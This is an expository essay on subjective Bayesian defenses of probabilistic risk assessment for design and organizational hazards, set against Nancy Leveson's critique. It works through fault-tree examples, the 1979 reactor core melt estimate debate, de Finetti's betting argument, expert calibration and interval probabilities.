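# Subjective Bayesian defenses of quantifying design and organizational hazards

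## The dispute over putting numbers on design and organizational hazards

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), sometimes called quantitative risk assessment, is a method of listing the accidents that could happen in an engineered system and estimating how likely and how harmful each is. The best-known early example is the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 report on accidents at American nuclear power plants. Engineers have since used the method on spacecraft, aircraft and offshore oil platforms.

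Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT who turned to software safety around 1980, thinks probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) misleads about the hazards that matter most. Engineers can measure failure rates for parts that wear out, but she argues that many accidents have other causes. Some begin with a design hazard, a danger in the requirements or design that exists even when every part works as specified. Others begin with an organizational hazard, a danger that comes from how an organization manages, pressures, informs or oversees its people. Leveson denies that anyone can give either kind of hazard a meaningful probability.

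Many risk analysts disagree, and much of their defense depends on what a probability is. On the subjective Bayesian view, a probability measures how strongly someone expects something, given what they know, and they revise it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Such a probability doesn't require a long record of failures, so an engineer can assign one to a hazard in a wiring diagram.

### Three questions and a fault tree

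The usual description of PRA comes from two American consultants who worked on nuclear risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers for one accident form a triplet of scenario, probability and consequence, and the risk of the system is the whole set of triplets:

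R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

They disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because multiplying can give a rare catastrophe the same value as a frequent nuisance. They preferred to sort the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The resulting curve shows the probability of at least a given amount of damage.

When accidents are too rare to count, the probabilities usually come from a fault tree. Bell Labs engineers first used one in 1961, on the Minuteman missile. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, set the technique down for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and works downward through its causes, stopping at events simple enough to have a known probability. Two kinds of gate join the boxes. Under an AND gate all the causes must occur, and the analyst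 multiplies their probabilities. Under an OR gate any one of them is enough, and the analyst adds. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Traditional Hazard Analysis*, a set of lecture slides from an MIT course on system safety, attaches a warning to this arithmetic: it assumes that the events are independent. (The addition is also only an approximation, though a close one when the probabilities are small.)

A pressure tank with two relief valves makes a small example. The main valve should open when the operator presses a button, and if it sticks, the operator should open the backup. The figures are illustrative:

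- Pressure rises above the safe limit 0.1 times a year.
- The main valve sticks shut with probability 0.01.
- The backup valve sticks shut with probability 0.01.
- The operator fails to open the backup with probability 0.03.

The backup protection is lost if the backup valve sticks OR the operator fails to act, which has a probability of 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04. The tank ruptures if the pressure rises AND the main valve sticks AND the backup protection is lost, which has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.00004 a year, or once in 25,000 years.

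Besides giving the total risk, the tree shows where the risk comes from. It contains two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause a rupture. The set with the operator's omission contributes three quarters of the risk, and the set with the stuck backup valve contributes the rest. An engineer with money for only one improvement would spend it on the operator's task.

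### What the tree leaves out

Suppose the requirement for the indicator light is that it comes on when power reaches the main valve. When the valve sticks, the light still comes on, as required, so the operator believes the valve has opened and the backup stays shut. The operator's chance of failing to act is then close to 1 instead of 0.03, and the tank ruptures 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.001 times a year. That is 25 times the first answer, with every hardware failure rate unchanged.

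Leveson reports such an accident in a US Air Force system. The operator ordered the main relief valve open and both lights came on, but the valve had not moved, and the system exploded. An extensive PRA had put a low probability on both valves failing together. That estimate was correct for that combination of failures, but the analysis did not cover the wiring.

A part can also work as designed in a situation its designers did not plan for. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an airliner landing at Warsaw, whose control logic allowed reverse thrust only with 6.3 tons of load on each main landing gear strut and the wheels turning at 72 knots or more. This was a sensible guard against reverse thrust in the air. But the aircraft landed in a crosswind on one wheel first, the wheels skimmed over water, and the reversers stayed shut. The pilots could not override the logic. A fault tree for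 "reversers do not operate on landing" would naturally include broken sensors, but in this case the sensors were working.

If a manager cancels the monthly valve test at the tank to save money, both valves corrode, and each might now stick one time in ten. The rupture rate becomes 0.1 × 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.03) = 0.0013 a year, about 33 times the original figure. The decision raises both valves' failure probabilities, which the tree treats as unrelated. An analyst who foresees this can add a box for it, called a "common cause", but must still find a probability that the manager will cancel the test.

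### Leveson's case, premise by premise

Leveson (2011) devotes a short section of *Engineering a Safer World* to PRA and makes the rest of her case in neighboring parts of the book and in a later paper. She makes several separate claims, some stronger than others.

Her most basic criticism is that accidents can happen without any component failing. Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, the leg sensors produced a spurious signal, as engineers knew they would. The software, following its requirements, treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the descent engines too early. Nobody had written a requirement to ignore the sensors while the craft was still more than forty meters up. In engineering, a component fails when it does not meet its requirements, and its reliability is the probability that it meets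 them. By those definitions, the legs and the software were both reliable, so a calculation based only on component reliabilities would leave out this accident. That seems right as a criticism of what analysts commonly include in their calculations.

Leveson thinks software makes the problem worse because it is the design of a machine without the physical machine. It doesn't wear out, and it does the same thing every time it gets the same inputs. She writes that nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years trace back to flawed requirements rather than coding errors, but she gives no count. Her data come from Robyn Lutz, who examined 387 software errors that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially hazardous errors arose mostly from wrong or missing requirements and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the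 rest of the system. These findings are good evidence about errors in testing those two spacecraft, but only indirect evidence about accidents.

Leveson also adopts the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's premise that organizations drift toward higher risk. People under pressure to save time and money reduce safety margins in small steps that each look reasonable locally, and the defenses weaken together. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson 2015) describes the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal this way. The plant was losing money and the company ordered cuts. Staff turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the toxic gas cool, and someone raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match. Two years before the 1984 release, auditors had noted most of the practices that led to it. An analyst who assumed that the flare tower, the gas scrubber and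 the refrigeration unit failed independently would have multiplied their failure rates and concluded that a simultaneous failure was too unlikely to worry about. But the same management decisions had put all three out of service at once. Leveson adds that such drift is not random, so people can predict and control it. This is an argument against assuming a fixed failure rate, but less clearly one against forecasting.

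Past data are also a poor guide to new designs. A failure rate from older oil platforms reflects those platforms' design errors and management habits, and a new feature or computer control can make the old record irrelevant. Leveson's strongest figures concern the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. The estimate was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the expected number of events in that time would have been about 0.005, and the chance of two or more roughly 1 in 74,000, which makes the result hard to attribute to bad luck. She also lists Chernobyl, Fukushima, *Challenger* and other disasters as accidents that earlier calculations had given a probability of one in a billion or less. This list is weaker evidence because it doesn't specify whether the probability is per hour, per year or something else, and because it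 omits systems with equally tiny estimates that had no disaster.

Leveson's last premise is that people judge likelihood badly. They look for evidence that agrees with them, rate an event as likely if examples come easily to mind, and stop searching once they have found one cause. If they cannot think of a way for something to happen, they may conclude that it cannot. They also see slow, cumulative change as less likely than a dramatic event, so they may underestimate the danger of drift. But Leveson says these biases affect estimates with and without probabilities, so this premise alone is not a reason to leave the numbers out. She has also criticized likelihood ratings expressed in words, in a paper on the risk matrix for the Army's Black Hawk helicopter.

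Leveson also makes a practical argument that does not depend on any theory of probability. If engineers knew enough about a design flaw to measure it, she writes, they would do better to fix it. In the Air Force case, the right response to the bad wiring was to rewire the lamp. This argument is persuasive for a flaw that someone has found and can cheaply remove. It offers less help with undiscovered flaws, or with a choice between two designs that may each contain some.

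Her alternative is an accident model called STAMP, in which accidents come from inadequate control over a system's behavior rather than from chains of failures. The controllers include operators, software, managers and regulators, each giving orders and receiving feedback. The hazard analysis built on STAMP, called STPA, involves no estimates of likelihood. In its two main steps, the analyst finds the control actions that would be unsafe, then works out how each could come about. For the tank, one unsafe control action is "the operator does not open the backup while the pressure is high and the main valve is shut". This could happen if the operator wrongly believes the main valve is open, and a search for what could produce that belief leads to the lamp. The same steps applied to the manager lead to the canceled test.

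### Two readings of a probability

Whether these premises rule out numbers depends on what the numbers mean. A probability can be read as a frequency, meaning the share of trials in a long series in which something happens, or as a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick reserved the word "probability" for degree of belief and tied it to frequency with the example of a lottery basket. If the basket holds well-mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1000, everyone feels a certain confidence that the next one drawn will be 632 or lower. They assigned that confidence the value 0.632. Someone who gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow is then as confident of the win as of drawing such a coupon, so the number has a definite meaning even though the race happens only once.

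A related distinction is between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation in the world, such as which of many identical valves will stick this year. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as whether valves of this make stick once in 50 demands or once in 200. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) links "aleatory" to the frequency meaning of probability and "epistemic" to the degree-of-belief meaning. An analyst who is unsure of a frequency can combine the two by spreading degrees of belief over its possible values. Kaplan and Garrick call this format "probability of frequency" and recommend it for PRA.

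The second reading, probability as degree of belief, lets an engineer assign a probability to an error in the lamp circuit at the tank, even though the circuit is either right or wrong and will be the same tomorrow. An engineer who has seen a few such lamps might be 5% confident that this one reports power instead of position. The expected rupture rate is then 0.95 × 0.00004 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000088 a year, more than twice the first answer. Leveson calls the probability of the Air Force wiring error "not quantifiable", and she argues in her 2015 paper that many of the errors that matter are not stochastic, meaning not random, so a probability cannot express their likelihood. She has a point if probability is frequency, because repeated trials of one circuit would give 0 or 1. The argument from non-randomness, including the part that rests on software doing the same thing every time, does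 not apply to probability as degree of belief.

Her other premises also raise problems for the degree-of-belief reading. The premise that accidents happen without component failure concerns completeness, the extent to which an assessment includes the scenarios that matter. An analyst who never thinks of the lamp has no degree of belief about it to enter. Drift means the frequency of accidents isn't constant, and a subjective Bayesian can allow for this only by forming a view of how the organization will behave in ten years. The poor record for new designs leaves the frequentist without data, while the subjective Bayesian can still give a number but has to admit that little evidence supports it. Biased judgment is, if anything, a bigger problem for the degree-of-belief reading, because on that reading the number is itself a judgment.

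Kaplan and Garrick did address completeness. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had objected that they could never trust the result of such an analysis, because the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this limit of the method but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, since every alternative to a reactor also has unlisted scenarios. They then proposed adding a category called "other" to the list for everything nobody had thought of. They argued that there is evidence about this category, because no such event has yet occurred, or it would already be on the list.

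Bayes' rule turns that evidence into a number by updating a prior, the degree of belief before the evidence, to a posterior, the degree of belief after it. Suppose an analyst gives even odds to two possibilities: unlisted accidents happen once in 100 plant-years, or once in 10,000. Then 500 plant-years pass without one. The chance of such a record is e⁻⁵, about 0.007, if the higher rate is true, and e⁻⁰·⁰⁵, about 0.95, if the lower one is. The posterior for the higher rate drops from 50% to about 0.7%. The calculation is sound, but it treats all 500 years as experience of plants like the one in question. If the plant in question uses software for control where the earlier ones used relays, or if its maintenance has been slipping for a decade, someone must decide how many of those years still count. Leveson's premise about past data applies fully to that decision.

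The defenders disagree about whether two rational people with the same information can arrive at different probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick followed the physicist E. T. Jaynes in holding that they cannot. Stricter subjectivists ask only for coherence, which means that each person's own degrees of belief must be consistent under the rules of probability. Leveson cites studies in which separate groups assessed the same system and produced widely different frequencies. On Kaplan and Garrick's view, the groups must have had different information or some of them reasoned badly. A strict subjectivist can accept the spread as honest disagreement, though that may not help a regulator who needs a single figure.

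### The replies, and whom they answer

Subjective Bayesians reply that a probability is always available, because a person can state a degree of belief for any hazard, however little data there is. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that with insufficient data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". They were arguing thirty years before *Engineering a Safer World*, against critics of the Reactor Safety Study and people who thought probability requires plentiful data.

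According to the process reply, PRA is valuable mainly for the structured work of producing it, more than for the final total. The MIT slides, some of them Leveson's own material, list a similar strength of fault trees: building one requires the analyst to think about the system in great detail.

According to the hidden-judgment reply, people who refuse to use numbers still judge likelihood, but in a way that others cannot check. The reply draws on a paper for the Hoover Institution in which Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a Stanford risk analyst, contrasts numerical results with qualitative ones that amount to adjectives, such as a "small" risk. In her 2015 paper, Leveson names Paté-Cornell as a leading proponent of using PRA to detect accident precursors.

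Few of the defenders reply to Leveson. Bjerga, Aven and Zio (2016) reply to her by name, as does Aven (2022), who also wants analysts to rate the knowledge behind each probability. Most of the others were answering the same objection from different critics, often before she published hers.

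## Turning expert opinion into a reactor core melt frequency

By the late 1970s, American light-water reactors, the standard commercial type, had run for about 310 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). None had had a core melt, so nobody could estimate the frequency of melts by counting them. The best-known near miss was the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which started when a worker used a candle to check for air leaks. The fire burned through bundled cables and disabled several safety systems at once. The Reactor Safety Study had calculated a melt frequency, but groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists disputed it.

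Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), two engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, nevertheless produced a core melt frequency in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*. They formed a prior from the reactors' record, including near misses, then updated it on the Reactor Safety Study's estimate, which they treated as the opinion of an expert who might be wrong. This put the availability reply into practice by producing a number from very little data. In the argument that followed, three decades before Leveson's book, two statisticians at national laboratories objected to how the engineers had used Bayesian methods, but not to the methods themselves.

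### Adding up melts and reactor-years

The calculation used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that can describe belief about an unknown frequency. Each curve has a shape parameter and a rate parameter, the latter measured here in reactor-years. The mean is the shape divided by the rate. To update the curve with new data, the analyst adds the number of melts observed to the shape and the number of reactor-years observed to the rate.

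Apostolakis and Mosleh counted the Browns Ferry fire as 0.03 of a melt, meaning a 3% chance that such a fire would melt the core. Bundled cables are a design hazard and using the candle was a work practice, so the estimate covered the kinds of hazard Leveson has in mind, but only through one judgment about one fire. They wanted a prior with a mean near 0.03/310, or 0.0001 melts a year, and only a 1% chance that the true frequency was above 0.015. They chose a shape of 0.12 and a rate parameter of 120, which gave the upper limit they wanted and a mean of 0.001. Because that mean was ten times their target, they considered the prior cautious.

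The Reactor Safety Study's most likely value for the core melt frequency was 0.000015 a year. After reading the study's critics, Apostolakis and Mosleh judged that this was most likely too low by a factor of ten. They expressed this judgment as a likelihood, a function that shows how well each possible frequency fits the evidence. The likelihood peaks at 0.00015 and has the same form as one for a record of one melt in 6,667 reactor-years. The posterior therefore has a shape of 0.12 + 1 = 1.12 and a rate parameter of 120 + 6,667 = 6,787. Its mean is 0.00017, or one melt in about 6,000 reactor-years, and 95% of its probability lies below 0.0005.

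Norman Rasmussen, who had directed the Reactor Safety Study, cited this analysis to Congress in February 1979 to support the Study's results. The support was weak because 6,667 of the 6,787 reactor-years in the sum represent the Study's own estimate, adjusted to account for criticism. Apostolakis and Mosleh later defended him, pointing out that he had quoted only their upper figure and had told the committee that other analysts might have judged differently.

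### Minus 0.88 of a melt

Easterling (1980), in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, argued that if the likelihood amounts to one melt in 6,667 reactor-years, adding 0.03 of a melt in another 310 should hardly matter. Pooling them gives 1.03/6,977, or 0.00015, the same peak as before to two digits. Yet the published posterior peaked at 0.000018, close to the Study's original figure, so only 310 reactor-years of experience had almost canceled the judgment that this figure was ten times too low.

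He traced the problem to the prior. A gamma curve with a shape above one peaks at the shape minus one, divided by the rate, so a prior shape of 0.12 counts as minus 0.88 of a melt and cancels most of the single melt in the likelihood. The same prior puts half its probability on frequencies below 0.000016 and 5% on frequencies below one melt in 13 trillion reactor-years, about a thousand times the age of the universe. This weight near zero comes from the shape of the curve, and nothing in the record supports it. A reactor fleet with a melt frequency of one in 100,000 has a 99.7% chance of running 310 reactor-years without a melt, so the clean record is almost as likely at that frequency as at a far smaller one.

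The table compares the results, in melts per 10,000 reactor-years.

| | 5th percentile | Peak | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 1979 posterior | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Critics' posterior | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Although the peaks differ by a factor of eight, the means differ by less than a factor of two, and the mean gives the probability of a melt in the next reactor-year. The critics' version also contains a prior, which treats all frequencies as equally likely on an ordinary scale. An analyst could just as well spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude. That prior counts as minus one melt in Easterling's accounting and gives a mean of 1.5 per 10,000, slightly below the 1979 figure. So Easterling was right about the extreme weight near zero, but a prior that counts as a negative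 number of melts can still be reasonable.

Martz (1979) had earlier objected, in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, that opinion belongs in the prior and data in the likelihood, and that the engineers had done the opposite. The order makes no mathematical difference, because Bayes' rule multiplies the two functions, but it matters in practice. An analyst who turns a record of melts into a prior has to choose the shape of the curve, which the usual likelihood formula would have fixed, and this calculation went wrong at that step.

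Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency"*, denied that data are free of judgment. Their example was the record of scrams, the emergency shutdowns that stop a reactor's chain reaction. From the same experience, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted one failure in 7,908 trials, while the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, on one of its readings, counted none in 114,332. The example shows that judgment enters the likelihood too, but it defends the method less well, because two competent organizations that can't agree on what happened are unlikely to agree on a posterior.

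Apostolakis and Mosleh (1980) best summed up their position in their answer to Easterling, *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency"*, where they wrote that "coherence is objectivity". They meant that an analyst is objective when the judgments are explicit and coherent, and that anyone who disagrees must be equally specific. They conceded the main point, that their prior had given more weight to very small frequencies than their knowledge could justify, and said they would have noticed this if they had checked the posterior values against their own earlier statements. They also called the assumption of a constant melt frequency a significant subjective decision that needed scrutiny, because plants differ so much and licensing had changed. Leveson's premise about drift is another reason to scrutinize that assumption.

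The episode supports their claim that explicit numbers make disagreement useful. Easterling needed about a page to identify the faulty assumption, and the people who had made it accepted the correction. The episode gives less support to equating coherence with objectivity. The original prior, likelihood and posterior were fully consistent under Bayes' rule, but the prior was still a bad description of the beliefs it was meant to represent.

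### Prices for tickets

Why should degrees of belief obey the rules of probability at all? The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti answered with bets. As Singpurwalla (2008), in *On the Quantification of Uncertainty and Enhancing Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, explains, de Finetti took a person's probability for an event to be a disposition to a two-sided bet. In other words, it is the price at which the person would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. An engineer who has to price tickets on the indicator lamp of a pressure tank can go wrong like this:

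- She prices a ticket that pays $1 if the lamp circuit is wrong at 10 cents.
- She prices a ticket that pays $1 if the circuit is right at 95 cents.
- She buys both for $1.05, exactly one of them pays, and she loses 5 cents whatever the circuit is like.

If her prices add up to less than $1, someone can buy both tickets from her and she loses again. She avoids a certain loss only if they add up to exactly $1. De Finetti used similar combinations of bets to derive the other rules of probability, apart from some refinements for infinite collections of events.

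The American statistician Leonard Savage started from choices instead. If a person's preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways, the person chooses as if weighing the possible outcomes by a single set of probabilities. Many risk analysts avoid money and compare the event with drawing a red ball from an urn, much like Kaplan and Garrick's lottery basket. *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment for practical decision making* (Aven and Zio, 2010) explains that they do so because a bet mixes a person's uncertainty with value judgments.

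Apostolakis carried this view into PRA. In 1990 he wrote that "Probability is always a measure of degree of belief", as Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) quote him in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development*. He regarded the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty as a convenience for studying complex systems. Singpurwalla applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, where attacks do not repeat in a way that would yield a frequency. The reasoning also covers Leveson's cases, including the faulty lamp circuit, though none of these writers was answering her.

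As Dawid (2018) stresses in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, de Finetti held that a probability only makes sense for something observable. This restriction matters more for organizational hazards than for design hazards. Someone can settle a bet on whether the lamp is wired correctly by opening the panel and looking, but nobody could settle a bet on "the safety culture at this plant is poor". To get a probability, the analyst would have to replace that statement with something like "a manager will cancel a monthly valve test before December". That is often possible, but the replacement may leave out much of what worried people about the plant.

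A melt frequency isn't observable either, so de Finetti had to explain why anyone should learn from frequencies. His answer was exchangeability, the judgment that the order of a series of events makes no difference to their joint probability. Anyone who judges an endless series of yes-or-no events exchangeable must, mathematically, treat it as if it had an unknown constant frequency, with degrees of belief spread over the possible values. As the record grows, that person's probability of a "yes" on the next event approaches the share of "yes" events observed so far.

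All of this depends on which events belong in the series. Dawid asks for the probability that a student called Thomas will fail his statistics exam. One could use Thomas's failure rate on other exams, other students' failure rate in statistics, the overall rate for all students and exams, or his record on earlier attempts. Similarly, a reactor's own history, the record of its design and the record of every plant run by the same company can each give a different figure, and coherence doesn't determine which one to use.

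### Two analysts who stay far apart

The sure-loss argument leaves the engineer free to choose very different probabilities. She avoids a certain loss whether she prices her two tickets at 5 and 95 cents or at 50 cents each. Shared evidence should bring people who start with different probabilities closer together, but it does so slowly when accidents are rare.

Here is an illustrative case. Two analysts hold gamma priors for a melt frequency, both with shape 0.5. The optimist's rate parameter is 5,000 reactor-years and the pessimist's is 500, so their means are 0.0001 and 0.001 a year. One melt then occurs in 400 reactor-years:

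- The optimist's mean becomes 1.5/5,400, or about 0.00028.
- The pessimist's mean becomes 1.5/900, or about 0.0017.

Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, and a tenfold gap has shrunk only to sixfold.

Because the shapes are equal, the ratio between the means after T reactor-years is (5,000 + T)/(500 + T), however many melts occur in that time. The ratio falls to two after 4,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 400 similar reactors would accumulate those in ten years, but a new design with ten units in service would need 400 years. The reply therefore works worst for new technology, where Leveson also trusts past data least.

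The melt does count against the optimist. The optimist's prior gave a 3.6% probability of exactly one melt in the 400 reactor-years, and the pessimist's gave 17%. A regulator who had trusted the two equally should now give the pessimist about 82% of the weight. The optimist need not share that conclusion, because coherence only requires updating on the melt, which the optimist has already done.

### Are the numbers any good?

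Coherent probabilities can still be badly calibrated. If someone is well calibrated, then, for example, about one in ten of the events to which they give a 10% probability will happen. De Finetti didn't think subjective probabilities were arbitrary. Dawid quotes him as holding that no fact can prove or disprove a belief, but also as willing to let comparisons with actual events influence his later judgments.

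Experts do not do well in such comparisons. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) reviews studies in which people gave ranges they were 95% sure contained a quantity's true value. In some studies, as few as 65% of the ranges contained it. O'Hagan, a Bayesian statistician who favors formal elicitation, warns that this may overstate the problem, because researchers may unconsciously pick quantities with surprising values. He also thinks people have trouble with small probabilities in themselves. He asked participants in one of his courses how long to allow for a taxi ride to Heathrow that usually takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure would be enough, and others first gave one they were "almost sure" would be enough. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but if people use 95% to mean little more than "very likely", they are unlikely to be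 much more precise when they give a probability of one in 10,000.

Answers also depend on how the analyst lays out the possibilities. O'Hagan describes a 1978 experiment in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. One group divided the probability among seven kinds of cause. Another group saw only three of these, plus "all other problems", and on average gave the three higher probabilities than the first group did. The probability of the omitted causes should have gone to "all other problems", but part of it went to the named causes. Each person's figures could still be coherent and add up to 100%. The result suggests that people would assign too little probability to the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick proposed for unlisted accidents, at least if they estimated it by judgment.

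Directly checking the calibration of core melt estimates takes decades. If one counts Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima as five melts in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, the frequency is 0.00025 per reactor-year, between the 1979 mean and the critics'. Both sides did respectably by this count, but it is weak evidence about either estimate because five events are few and the reactors were very different. Apostolakis, in later lecture slides, points out that such worldwide figures assume nominally identical reactors under the same regulation. The count also depends on how a melt is defined. Lewis (1988), in another Bayesian analysis of American reactors, defined it as "core on the floor". Three Mile Island doesn't count under that definition, because the melted fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel.

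Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed an indirect check. Each expert also answers questions from the same field that the organizers know the answers to, and experts who do well on these get more weight in the combined result. The method assumes that skill on the test questions carries over to the real one, which is plausible for corrosion rates but harder to believe for how a plant's managers will behave in ten years. Where no test data exist, Singpurwalla recommends adjusting an expert's probabilities by one's own assessment of that expert, which is coherent but adds a second judgment to the expert's. Apostolakis and Mosleh had already done this when they raised the Reactor Safety Study's estimate by a factor of ten.

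Combining experts' opinions is a separate difficulty because the sure-loss argument is about one person's bets. O'Hagan notes that a mathematical average of several experts' distributions does not represent anyone's belief, and that a group "consensus" may be more of a compromise. He cites Simon French's result that no fixed formula for combining experts satisfies two reasonable consistency conditions. Producing a single figure for a regulator therefore also requires choosing whom to trust and how much.

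### Ranges instead of single numbers

The statistician Peter Walley dropped the assumption that a person must name one price. An engineer who knows little about the lamp circuit might pay up to 2 cents for the ticket that pays $1 if the circuit is wrong, and sell it only for 20 cents or more. At prices in between, she does neither. Nobody can force a sure loss on her with those prices, so the betting argument requires a single probability only if she must be ready to either buy or sell at any price. For Walley, her lower probability is 0.02 and her upper probability is 0.20, and the gap between them reflects how little she knows.

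Ignorance is particularly hard to express as a single probability. In *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis in PRA Logic Model Quantification*, Guarro (2014) considers a system that fails if either of its two parts fails. Ten tests produce one failure, caused by the first part. If the analyst claims no prior knowledge of the parts, and so spreads belief evenly from 0 to 1 for each, the system's expected failure probability after the tests is 24%. If the analyst instead claims no prior knowledge of the system as a whole, it is 17%. Guarro attributes the difference to contradictory priors, since an even spread for the parts implies an uneven one for the system. With ten independent parts, complete "ignorance" about each would mean 99.9% confidence that the system fails. His remedy is to make the priors for the parts and the system consistent. This restores coherence,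 but the analyst then has to choose whether to assume ignorance about the parts or about the system.

Many Bayesians see no reason here to abandon single probabilities. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty, and that the imprecision lies in what experts manage to state, not in the probabilities themselves. They were responding to problems set for a 2002 workshop in Albuquerque on expressing uncertain expert knowledge. Dennis Lindley, a leading British Bayesian, also wanted to improve how probabilities are measured rather than replace them. Cooke (2004), writing about the same problems and drawing on more than 10,000 elicitations at Delft, complained that many advocates of alternatives seemed unfamiliar with operational definitions, which are rules that tie a number to something one can observe or do.

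Their best argument is about decisions. Say that checking the lamp costs $1,000 and leaving a wrong circuit in place costs $10,000. Checking is worth the money if the probability of a wrong circuit is above 0.1. With a range of 0.02 to 0.20, the engineer can't tell whether to check, but she still has to decide. Whichever she does, she acts as if the probability were on one side of 0.1. A defender of ranges can accept this and still think it useful for the engineer's manager to know that the evidence didn't settle the question.

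Flage and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They think single subjective probabilities are defensible when the person who assesses the risk also makes the decision. But usually an analyst assesses the risk and someone else decides, such as a politician who has no reason to adopt the analyst's beliefs. They also acknowledge that ranges require the analyst to supply two numbers where one already seemed arbitrary, and that in their experience people need a lot of training to do it. When knowledge is poor, they recommend keeping exact probabilities and describing the knowledge behind them, with ranges where the information naturally comes in that form.

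Disagreement over a single input can be such a case. If experts disagree about only one quantity, its lowest and highest plausible values give a range that they may all accept. The two reactor analysts, whose priors differ only in the rate parameter, could jointly report 0.00028 to 0.0017 melts a year. A regulator with a limit of 0.001 would then know that their figures fall on either side of it, whereas the average of the two, 0.00097, would pass.

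## What reactor, shuttle and incinerator assessments found besides their totals

The process reply is that analysts may learn something useful from trying to calculate a total, even if they can't agree on it. Apostolakis, one of the two engineers behind the 1979 core melt estimate, later made this argument in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003). He wrote that analysts perform PRA to understand how a system can fail and which failures matter most, "not to produce a set of numbers". In his experience, good analysts become more suspicious of a report as its probabilities get lower.

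The paper appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2004. Apostolakis was answering newspaper articles and campaign groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had attacked nuclear risk studies in 2000. He did not mention Leveson, although both taught at MIT by then.

### Three assessments

Before the Reactor Safety Study, nuclear safety experts thought that severe core damage was extremely unlikely and would be catastrophic if it happened. Nobody had put a figure on how unlikely it was. The study's analysts calculated that it would happen once every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, much more often than the experts had expected. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that means once every 100 to 1,000 years. The analysts also showed that the consequences would not always be catastrophic. They identified a path that traditional safety analysis had missed, by which radioactivity could bypass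 the containment building, the sealed structure that should hold it in.

The second case concerns the auxiliary power units on the space shuttle's orbiter. Engineers had examined them with failure modes and effects analysis, a method of working out the effects of each part's failure. They had identified 313 scenarios and put 106 on a list of critical items. In a later PRA, 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those 20 were not on the list. At least 88 of the 106 critical items therefore contributed no more than 1% between them.

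Apostolakis does not say whether the two missing scenarios were among the original 313. If they were, quantification restored two scenarios that engineers had already found and screened out. If they weren't, the PRA team had searched better. The 99% also covers only the risk in the model. If causes outside the model carried as much risk as everything in it, those 20 scenarios would account for about half of the true total.

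Analysts did the PRA for Tooele, the US Army's chemical weapons incinerator, while the plant was still under construction. They found that one scenario dominated the risk to workers: vapor from the chemical agents could build up and ignite in an airlock that fed a furnace. The builders added a vent, and the operators limited how long any item could stay in the airlock. The danger came at least partly from the airlock's design and planned use, so this is a good counterexample to any claim that PRA can't find design hazards. Apostolakis had served on the expert panel that reviewed the assessment, so he knew it well but was not an outside judge of its success.

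### What stays out of the numbers

Apostolakis acknowledged that analysts can estimate human error in routine work such as maintenance, but do much worse with errors during an accident, especially crew actions that make it worse. PRA also leaves out the successful rescues that crews improvise, so its omissions do not all make the estimate too low, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

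He credited analysts for not assigning failure rates to software. Many published models assigned such rates by treating a program as a black box, which he thought required dubious assumptions. He preferred research into how software can fail, and for protection he relied on traditional measures such as extensive testing and diverse software systems.

He observed that managers of hazardous plants say they put safety first, but experience shows they don't always. People find it fairly easy to blame a bad safety culture after an accident, but nobody had found indicators that would identify one beforehand. He thought PRA would not include the influence of culture on crews "for a very long time, if ever".

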